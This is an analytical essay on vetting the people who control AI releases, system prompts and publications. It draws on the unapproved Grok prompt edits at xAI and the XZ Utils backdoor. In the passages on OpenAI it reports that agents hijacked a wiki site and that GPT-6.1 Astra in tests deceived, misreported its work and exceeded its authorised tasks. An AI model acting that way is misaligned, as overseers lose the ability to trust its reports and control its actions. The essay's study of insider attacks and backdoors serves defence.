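# Vetting the people who decide what an AI developer releases and publishes

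## Who holds release authority, and what vetting can check

At companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, a small number of people decide what reaches the public. They approve or stop the release of a model, change the instructions that a released model follows, and decide what the company publishes about its tests. Checking whether people in such positions deserve trust, both before they are appointed and while they serve, is called personnel security. Governments have practised it for decades, largely to protect secrets. AI developers have used it mostly to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent.

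*Release authority* is the power to approve, change or block what a developer makes available, such as a model or an update. *Editorial authority* is the power to decide what the developer publishes and in what words. *Vetting* means checking a person's identity, history, ties and conduct. A person with release or editorial authority can do great damage without stealing any files, so protecting that authority is a different problem from preventing theft. It is not obvious how much of this damage vetting can prevent.

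### Four kinds of authority

Approving a release is the most visible of these powers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets out how the company does it. In-house experts first assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain those dangers and its reasons for going ahead. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, approve it and make the final decision on any development or deployment that follows from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report themselves only when the case for going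 ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to risks that other developers already create.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) divides the work differently. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The group can recommend approving a deployment, doing more evaluation, or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

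These arrangements are changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An outsider who knows the names of the committees may still not know who does the assessments under them.

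A second power is editing system prompts and behaviour rules. A system prompt gives a deployed model standing instructions that shape its answers to every user. Behaviour rules, such as the public constitution that Anthropic writes for its Claude models, shape the model during training. Whoever edits these texts changes the product without releasing a new one, and so holds both release and editorial authority. The governance section of Anthropic's policy does not mention system prompts. Quick edits can help fix safety problems. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) records a plan from October 2024 to adjust a model's prompting when users find a way round its safety limits that engineers cannot fix at once. But if prompts can be edited quickly, it is also easier to edit them for the wrong reasons, as xAI found in 2025 when someone changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without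 approval.

The clearest example of editorial authority is clearing papers and system cards for publication. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's rules are most detailed for Risk Reports. The company may cut material from the public version to obey the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons, but it has to disclose that it made each cut and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the uncut final report, so many people could notice a misleading omission.

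Reuters reported in early September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site that spring, and that officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. On 16 September the company published a disclosure framework. Researchers now report misbehaviour by models to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Nothing in these accounts suggests disloyalty, and OpenAI's reason is at least arguable. But someone who wanted to hide a finding could have given the same reason, and the new framework leaves the first judgement to a few senior people.

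Finally, some people can review or veto releases on safety grounds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers the published policies of twelve developers. Nine of the policies contain conditions for halting a deployment, and all twelve contain some provision for accountability. Safety reviewers can fail by letting a dangerous model through or by blocking a release or repair that ought to go ahead.

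OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 involved several of these powers. The company had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that researchers had flagged the behaviour, and that Astra had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. Neither article names the person or body that made the decision. In November, OpenAI cited Astra in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as a model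 it had held back for lack of time to meet its standards, and wrote that a model now needs a safety review to move from each stage to the next.

The public record therefore describes a decision that looks sound, but not who made it. The words "didn't quite" in that record suggest the margin was narrow. If it was, someone who wanted Astra on the market, for money or on behalf of another party, would only have needed to interpret the same results more generously, without falsifying any.

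### Harm without theft

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write that employees or contractors with privileged access may misuse internal models, maliciously modify them, or copy them out (exfiltrate them). They sort the resulting harms into sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse of a model inside the company, and theft of the weights, and point out that only theft takes the model out of the developer's control. This is a wider view than in most writing about insiders at AI developers, which starts from the model weights.

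Harm through release authority fits this scheme badly. When an official approves a model that should have stayed in the laboratory, the company itself releases it, so the harm involves neither theft nor misuse inside the company. When a manager removes an awkward result from a system card, the nearest category is sabotage of safety research, but the removal may deceive readers while leaving the research intact. When an editor alters a system prompt, every user receives the altered answers through the normal channel.

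A corrupt approval is harder to detect than a theft. A thief has to move data, and security staff can log that movement, limit it or set an alarm for it. A corrupt approval carries the same authorized signature as an honest one, so someone has to judge the decision on its merits to tell them apart, which takes expertise and access to the evidence. Harm done through authority can be easier to undo, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or restore an old prompt, but cannot recall stolen weights. This advantage disappears if the developer has published the weights. It also helps little when someone suppresses a finding, because people cannot correct an omission they do not know about.

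Existing safeguards focus more on access to model weights than on release decisions. METR found provisions on weight security in eleven of the twelve policies. Anthropic's October 2024 plan included authorisation by several people and mandatory code review to remove standing access to the weights. This applies the *two-person rule*, which requires two authorised people to approve or carry out an action together. In this plan, the rule limits who can reach the weights, not who can approve a release. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the security standard it then applied to its more dangerous models so that it excluded threats from sophisticated insiders and from insiders compromised by a state.

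Anthropic's current policy comes closer to addressing the problem of authority in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI systems can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls or monitoring strong enough that no employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", can bypass internal rules on how staff use the models. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. This recommendation is also aimed at people who use or modify powerful models for harm, and a chief executive who approves a bad release through the proper procedure does not break any usage rule.

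Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports resembles a two-person rule for releases, since both the chief executive and the RSO have to approve. The value of the second approval depends on how free the RSO is to refuse. The RSO works for a company that the chief executive runs, and both face the same commercial pressure. Requiring two approvals therefore protects well against one person acting alone, but less well when both want to launch.

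### Loyalty, reliability and insider risk

A bad approval can result from a lack of loyalty or a lack of reliability. *Loyalty* means not serving one's own interests, or another party's, against the duties of the post. *Reliability* means doing those duties soundly and consistently, including under stress. Suppose a reviewer believes in the company's safety rules and has no outside ties. Two days before launch, after a week of bad sleep, she approves a system card without opening the file that contains the failed test. She is loyal but was unreliable that day, and a search of her finances and foreign contacts would have found nothing.

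*Insider risk* is the risk that someone with authorised access or authority causes harm with it, deliberately or not, so it covers both failings. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider more narrowly as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, though they also allow that some insiders act unwittingly. Martin is a former head of the British government's centre for protective security, and Mercer works on AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute. They write mainly about AI systems as insiders, but they build on what practitioners know about human insiders.

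They adopt a model in which a trustworthy person has four qualities: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Loyalty corresponds roughly to the first two, and reliability to the last two. This helps to explain why a good record can mislead, since colleagues see competence and consistency every day but only infer intentions. Martin and Mercer make a similar point about language models. Because the models are nearly always right, users may trust them too much and miss one very damaging falsehood. The same reasoning applies to a person who has been right for years.

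Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders became active after joining the organisation, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If so, an employer who checks people only at hiring will miss most of the problem, because there is little to discover at that point. But Martin and Mercer also warn that the most capable insiders may never be detected, and a patient infiltrator is the sort of person who would be missing from a count of known insiders.

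### Measures before and after trust

Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into three categories. *Pre-trust measures* come before a person gets access. The employer checks the person's identity documents, criminal record, education and past jobs, and may look for large debts, psychological vulnerabilities or associations with hostile parties. *In-trust measures* apply once the person has access. They include confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, software that flags unusual behaviour on a computer system or stops data from leaving it, and aftercare, which is continued attention to people already in post. *Foundations* are the capabilities that the other measures depend on, such as governance and culture.

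Data-loss prevention software is nearly useless for overseeing people with release authority, since a bad approval moves no data. A reporting channel is more promising, because the people who worked on the evidence for a decision are best placed to notice if it is strange. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose between recipients. If the report concerns the conduct of the RSO, at least one recipient is a member of the board. That provision covers cases where the person under suspicion is the one who normally receives the complaints.

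Checking people's interests before trusting them is also useful, and published examples show where developers do it. An outside organisation that reviews an Anthropic Risk Report must have no financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, must have neither a financial interest in Anthropic nor a close personal relationship, such as sharing a home, with anyone at the company. The policy's governance section sets no such test for the chief executive or the RSO, who make the final decision and presumably have a financial stake in it. Anthropic may well vet both of them, but one would not expect a safety policy to say so. At OpenAI, concern about interests seems to have changed the membership of an oversight body. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was to lead the company's safety committee, but in September 2024 OpenAI reconstituted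 it without him, under Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024) interpreted this as a response to worries about conflicts of interest.

It is uncertain how well any of these measures works. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as an immature discipline that relies heavily on custom and has limited empirical evidence for many of its practices. Practitioners still struggle to find valid predictors of who will become an insider threat. Certain personality traits, such as narcissism and psychopathy, are associated with a slightly higher risk, but the link is too weak to justify denying anyone a job. An AI developer that copied a state security service's entire personnel security system would therefore adopt many practices that nobody has shown to work.

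### The person, the decision and the output

Vetting checks the person, but a developer can also check the decision and the output. A weakness in one of these checks need not be a weakness in the others, so a developer does not have to take its officials on trust even where vetting falls short.

Checking the person means looking at their identity, history, ties and conduct. It is the only one of the three checks that can give warning before harm occurs, and the only one that bears directly on loyalty. It cannot show whether a particular approval was right.

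Checking the decision means examining whether the required people took part, what evidence they had, and whether their reasons hold up. The two-person rule and board approval are checks of this kind. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. That review is designed to assess procedure, not whether the outcomes were good, so an official who followed every step but judged badly or dishonestly would pass.

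Checking the output means examining the model, prompt or report itself, whoever produced it. Another team can rerun the tests or compare the live system prompt with the version the company approved. An outside reader can compare a public report with the uncut original. Anthropic's rules for external review provide for a check of this last kind. Reviewers receive the report with only the cuts the law requires, comment publicly on its reasoning, and judge whether the cuts in the public version bear on their disagreements with it. The review is compulsory only when cuts have removed information essential to judging the risk and the report covers a model able to automate AI research. Anthropic itself determines whether a model has reached that level. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

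Checks on the output work against both disloyal and unreliable people, without anyone having to guess their motives. But someone competent has to repeat part of the work, often in the last days before a launch, and a check made after publication may come too late. These checks are weakest against omissions. A reviewer can test the claims in a system card but is unlikely to notice that an experiment was left out. To learn of it, the developer still depends on the loyalty and reliability of the people who knew about it.

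Most organisations rely on a *track record*, a person's observed past work and conduct, as evidence of how that person will act, because it is cheaper than any of these checks. An employer can learn more about reliability from years of work in the real job, under real deadlines, than from an interview with an investigator. *Formal verification* of a person, meaning documented checks by someone other than the person's colleagues, costs money, takes time and may turn away good people. But colleagues are poor judges of a friend, and someone who plans to abuse a position has every reason to build up a good record first. People also usually earn their record in posts with less power than the one it wins them, so an engineer with ten faultless years may never have had the final say on a release.

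Anyone vetting the people who control an AI developer's releases and publications has to decide when a track record is enough, and when an independent check of the person, the decision or the output would add something the record can't. AI developers have only a few years of experience with this question. Open-source software projects, broadcasters, security services and pathogen laboratories have faced it for longer, sometimes after a trusted person had already caused harm.

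## Unapproved changes to Grok's instructions at xAI, 2025

In February and again in May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, without approval. The altered answers went straight to users of Musk's social network X. Both incidents bear directly on release and editorial authority, since nobody stole model weights or opened a secret file. A third failure, in July, came from a code change that xAI did not describe as unauthorised. Most of what is publicly known about who made the changes, and why, comes from xAI.

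### The February instruction

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and the model soon embarrassed the company. Users posted screenshots in which it named Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty, and xAI hurried out a patch. A few days later a user asked Grok to print the instructions it followed when answering a question about the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. According to eWeek, the list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

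Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. He wrote that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, also reported Babuschkin's remark that the employee came from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

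xAI did have a review process at the time. Babuschkin said that code reviewers had missed the change, and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) places the lapse just before a larger update went live. This sits awkwardly with his statement that the employee asked nobody. Perhaps the employee never raised the idea with a manager, but submitted an edit that a reviewer then passed without noticing the sentence. If so, the review took place and failed.

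xAI did not say when the instruction went live or how many employees could have added it. Grok 3 had been public for about a week, so an edit to its prompt can have lasted only days. Users found it even though, as The Decoder pointed out, the same prompt contained an order never to display it. Babuschkin explained that order as a precaution against the text slipping into answers by accident, and he took the discovery as a sign that open prompts worked.

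Outsiders could see the instruction directly, but the claims about the employee's motive and former employer, the missed review and Musk's lack of involvement all come from Babuschkin's posts, at least one of which he later deleted.

### The May edit

xAI's statement on the second incident, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, is precise about the time and vague about the person. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an unauthorised modification to the prompt of the Grok bot on X directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had circumvented the code review that xAI already required for prompt changes. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk often posts, in reply to questions that had nothing to do with it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions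 about the renaming of HBO, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match.

X users noticed first, as they had in February. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and received an answer about attacks on white farmers. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that someone had evidently hard-coded the response, because a chatbot's wording normally varies and these replies made nearly identical points. She also thought that whoever did it had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. If she was right, the same edit done correctly would have changed only the answers about South Africa, and it might have stayed in place much longer.

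xAI fixed the bot that same Wednesday, which means the edit lasted less than a day. The company's explanation followed late on Thursday. It did not name the editor or explain how the change got past the review, and Engadget noted that it was also silent on what had happened to the staff involved. xAI did not even write outright that an employee was responsible, although its promise to stop employees from editing without review implies it. The phrase "rogue employee" appeared in a reply that Grok generated for a user. A chatbot has no independent knowledge of who edited its prompt, so that reply is not evidence.

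xAI's account may be incomplete. When Grok later questioned the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, xAI blamed the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. An edit that dictated one response on one topic is hard to reconcile with this, unless the edit was broader than xAI described. Before xAI gave any explanation, the investor Paul Graham wrote that the episode seemed like a bug from a recently applied patch. He hoped it wasn't, because it would be very bad if the people who control widely used AI systems used them to editorialise. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentioned older questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had meddled with Grok's outputs for political reasons.

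No public evidence ties Musk to the May edit, though its topic makes it natural to suspect him. An owner who can order a change through the normal route has little reason to evade review, unless he wants to be able to deny the order later.

### Disloyalty, poor judgement or weak permissions

xAI's own account is enough to establish that its permissions were weak. In February an employee could put a sentence into a live product that no reviewer had knowingly accepted. In May someone could avoid the reviewers altogether, which suggests that the review was a rule for staff to follow and not a technical barrier. What remains open is whether the people who exploited these gaps were disloyal or merely foolish, and that affects which safeguard would have helped.

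If the people who made the changes were disloyal, background screening, the measure designed for this, would probably have found little. The only fact Babuschkin gave about the February employee's past was a job at OpenAI, whose executives Musk was feuding with. xAI presumably knew about that job when it hired the person. The May edit looks more like the result of political conviction, which a check of identity, debts or criminal record does not reveal. A probation period before employees could edit prompts would have delayed a determined person, who could behave well until it ended. An enforced second approval would have stopped anyone acting alone, if the second person read the change and did not share the editor's aim.

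By Babuschkin's account, poor judgement better explains the February incident. He wrote that the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". Screening would not have prevented such a mistake, but probation might well have, because a new employee would have had to take the idea to a colleague, who could have warned that users would find a hidden instruction protecting the owner and be furious. xAI has not disclosed how long the editor in the May incident had worked there, so it is impossible to say whether probation would have made a difference then.

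xAI already had a second approval step in February, and it failed. A reviewer who looks for faults in software can easily miss an English sentence that causes no error when the program runs. To catch such a sentence, the company would have to show each altered line of the prompt separately to someone whose job is to judge its effect on Grok's answers.

Enforcement matters as much as attention. Under an enforced rule, the software that sends a prompt to users would reject any version without a second person's recorded approval. This two-person rule would have blocked a lone editor in May, whatever the motive. Screening and probation can only reduce the number of people likely to misuse a weakly controlled permission. But unless a second approver is on call, enforcement would also block urgent repairs. Days before the February incident, xAI had to change Grok's prompt quickly to stop it from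 naming people who should be executed.

### The appeal to culture

Babuschkin's remark about culture is a claim about loyalty. It implies that a person who had absorbed xAI's values would not have made the edit, and that this employee still had a competitor's habits. But the edit protected Musk's reputation. Someone who wanted to serve OpenAI had no obvious reason to do that unless they planned to embarrass xAI, and there is no sign of such a plan. The employee may have been too eager to please the owner.

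It therefore matters whether an xAI employee is loyal to the company's stated aim or to Musk personally. Musk advertised Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and an employee loyal to that aim would have left the sources alone, while one loyal to Musk might have hidden them. The Decoder found that by April 2025 Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and instead answered that the question was hard to settle. After trying several phrasings, the outlet inferred that xAI had changed the behaviour deliberately. If that inference is right, the company chose to produce much the same result as the new employee it had corrected, who had perhaps misjudged the method but understood the company's culture fairly well.

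Outsiders also cannot check this explanation, because nobody can measure how much of a company's culture a person has absorbed. Length of service is a poor measure, since it shows only that the person has fitted in. Focusing on culture also draws attention away from the reviewers who let the sentence through. Three months later, another unapproved edit reached users.

### The antisemitic posts of July

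Grok caused a larger scandal in July, apparently without anyone breaking a rule. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that the X bot depended on. According to xAI, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally restored old instructions that were no longer supposed to apply. Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI later removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

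Vetting the programmers for loyalty would not have helped here if xAI's account is true. A second approver would have caught the problem only by working out which old instructions the new code would load. Checking the updated bot's output on a few hundred ordinary posts before release would have been more likely to catch it.

Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed its published instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The software developer Simon Willison at first guessed that these lines had caused Grok's offensive posts. xAI then blamed different lines, including a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's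 published prompts. Another commentator, Ian Bicking, doubted that a prompt's wording could explain the posts at all, since small edits do not make other companies' models express Nazi views.

### What became of the remedies

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed.

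xAI began publishing its prompts at once, and for a while this was useful because journalists and programmers could read the authorised changes of July. When users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, xAI added a line telling it to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, links to the exact edit. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still listed xAI as regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, including those for Grok 4 and the bot on X. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Anthropic published the prompts of its Claude apps, but not the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

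xAI seems to have stopped publishing changes to its prompts soon afterwards. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's public collection of prompts, showed that the last update was six months old. xAI may have left the prompts unchanged during that time, but it more likely stopped publishing the changes, since it had revised the prompts several times in July 2025 alone. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory that published the system prompts of its chat products.

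xAI may restore some disclosure because it has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under that chapter, developers should include the system prompt in a report on each model, but the measure covering the prompt does not mention a public log of edits. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded the signature but gave xAI an overall grade of F and found no detailed specification of how Grok should behave.

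xAI has let another public record decay in a similar way. Its online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, uses a language model to write articles and judge corrections that readers suggest. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined more than 225,000 suggested edits and found no decision on any of them in the three months before their study. The public feed of edits had disappeared earlier in the year. The log had also become unreliable, because it now marked as rejected some corrections that xAI's system had once approved and that still stood in the articles. Grokipedia is a different product, and its troubles say nothing directly about Grok's prompts. They do show how little a company's public log is worth as an audit trail if the company can abandon or rewrite it without notice.

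Much less is public about the other two promises. xAI never specified the added checks, so outsiders cannot tell whether a second approval is now technically required or just expected. In July, less than eight weeks after xAI announced the monitoring team, Grok's antisemitic posts continued for most of a day. The team may not have been in place yet, or it may have raised the alarm and nobody acted. It is unclear whether the team still existed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that year of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but a safety team does different work from a team that monitors replies, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

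Publishing prompts can be a check on the people who edit them, since a dishonest editor then has to expect thousands of readers. This works only if the published text matches what Grok receives. Willison traced the gap between the two in July to xAI's practice of copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and proposed updating the collection automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An employee who made an unapproved edit would then also publish it. Old instructions elsewhere in the code could still escape notice, and readers would still see a harmful edit only after it had reached users.

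### When the owner gives the order

All these safeguards depend on someone at xAI wanting to stop the edit. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, a particular concern of his, according to WUSF (2025), a Florida radio station. Musk also works on the prompt himself. On 12 July he posted that he had spent several hours trying to use it to keep Grok from being either too "woke" or "mechahitler", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) shows.

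To measure the effect of such changes, The New York Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the answers shifted towards conservative positions, sometimes directly after Musk had complained. By 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So Musk's control over the answers is imperfect. The test also cannot show who ordered each change, and Fortune (2025) reported that month that it was unclear whether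 Musk was behind them.

Still, he plainly has the power to direct Grok's answers, and vetting xAI's staff does not restrain that power. An employee who carries out the owner's instruction is acting with authority, and selecting employees for loyalty to the company makes them more likely to comply. A second approval adds little when both approvers can lose their jobs for refusing. Some governments vet senior managers as well as their subordinates, but nobody inside a private company ranks above the owner and could act on a bad result.

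Employees' loyalty to their role can require them to refuse an order, and they would have stronger grounds for refusing if xAI had published a specification of how Grok should behave. Without one, an engineer told to change Grok's answer about the greatest threat to civilisation can object only as a matter of personal opinion.

That leaves checks by people the owner does not employ. The New York Times could compare versions of Grok because it had the old system prompts. If xAI no longer publishes new prompts, reporters can still record how Grok's answers change, but it will be much harder to show that someone at the company caused the changes.

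## XZ Utils: release rights earned through two years of good work

The people who changed Grok's instructions either avoided xAI's review or got something through it that should have been stopped. The attacker who put a backdoor into XZ Utils in February 2024, using the name Jia Tan, didn't need to do either, because the project had already given that person the right to publish its releases. XZ Utils is a free set of file compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Anyone can read its source code, so there were no secrets to steal, and the case bears directly on release authority. According to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026), nobody yet knew in July 2026 who was behind the name.

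### From first patch to first release

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, mostly alone and without pay. On 29 October 2021 Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small file of editor settings, and a month later a fix to how the software was built. Other harmless patches followed, and Collin merged the first of these into the code in February 2022, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* by the programmer Russ Cox (2024).

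Then strangers began to complain. On 22 April someone calling himself Jigar Kumar protested that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had accepted four others. On 19 May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future. The messages became harsher in June, when Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues and other things limited what he could do. He added that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

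The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the complainants' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks someone probably invented these people to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. Their effect is unclear. Collin mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived, and he had already received a good deal of help off the list, so the pressure may only have hastened a decision that Jia Tan's work would have brought about anyway.

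The handover took months. In November 2022 Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached both him and Jia Tan. By 30 December Jia Tan was merging changes directly into the code. Collin published version 5.4.1 in January 2023, and on 18 March Jia Tan published 5.4.2, less than seventeen months after sending the first patch. Two days later Jia Tan changed the settings of a Google service that searches software for bugs so that its reports on XZ went to Jia Tan. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), which reconstructs the attack from the project's code history and messages, dates Jia Tan's first release to December 2022 but describes the same gradual transfer of control.

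### The compromised releases

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added files that looked like ordinary test data but contained the backdoor. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. On affected computers, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands without logging in. It caused errors that other developers' tools reported, so on 9 March Jia Tan published version 5.6.1 with a repaired backdoor and a misleading explanation of the repair.

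The backdoor needed a trigger, which Jia Tan put in the release packages, the bundles of files that Linux distributors download, but not in the public source code. Release packages routinely contain extra files, so distributors had no reason to find the difference strange. Collin's *xz backdoor* (2024) confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both packages. The digital signatures were genuine and correctly identified who had made the packages, but they could not show that this person was honest.

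Jia Tan also urged distributors to adopt the new versions, writing to a Fedora developer in February and filing a request with Ubuntu on 28 March. Someone using the name "Hans Jansen", who had no other presence online, asked Debian to update on 25 March, and Debian updated its development version to 5.6.1 on 27 March. In 2023, someone using the same name had contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on.

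Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had meanwhile noticed that logins on Debian test installations were using too much processor time. He timed a failed login at about 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ and 0.3 seconds without it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He traced the delay to the backdoor, warned Debian privately on 28 March and told the public the next day. Few Linux systems had adopted the releases by then, and most that had were test versions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

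Freund was investigating slow software and had no suspicions about Jia Tan. He could find the cause because he could inspect the program and its source. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 government meeting on software supply chains said users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, whereas users of open-source software can trust the code and the process that delivered it. Users of a closed AI model also have to trust the vendor. They can report an odd answer, as Grok's users did, but they cannot trace it to its cause.

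### What a good record proves

Jia Tan's record looked excellent until the attack. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches under that name across several projects. Collin reviewed almost three years of changes to XZ and confirmed eight as malicious. Most of Jia Tan's apparently legitimate work is still in the code, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious contributors.

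Bayes' rule shows how far such a record should have reassured Collin. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a contributor is an impostor before anyone looks at their record. The likelihood ratio is the probability that an impostor would produce this record, divided by the probability that an honest contributor would. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds that the contributor is an impostor once the record is known.

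Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 contributor in 1,000 is an impostor and that a patient impostor would produce two years of good work 90% as often as an honest person. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 0.9 gives posterior odds of 0.9 to 999. Two years of good work therefore lower the probability that a contributor is an impostor from 0.10% to 0.09%. Nobody knows the true base rate of impostors in open-source software, but whatever it is, a ratio of 0.9 barely changes the probability.

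The ratio is close to 1 because an impostor who wants release rights has to do good work to get them. The same record is much better evidence of reliability. Suppose that 1 contributor in 5 is careless, and that careless people produce such a record only 1% as often as careful ones. The record then lowers the chance that this contributor is careless from 20% to about 0.25%. So Collin had good reason to believe that Jia Tan was competent, but not that he was loyal.

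After the first few good patches, the likelihood ratio for each new one is almost exactly 1, because an impostor who plans to behave well until the day of the attack will keep writing good patches. If each good patch instead had a ratio of 0.99, the ratios for 500 patches would multiply to less than 0.007 and reduce the suspicion to about 1 in 150,000. That multiplication is valid only if an impostor decides afresh each time whether to behave.

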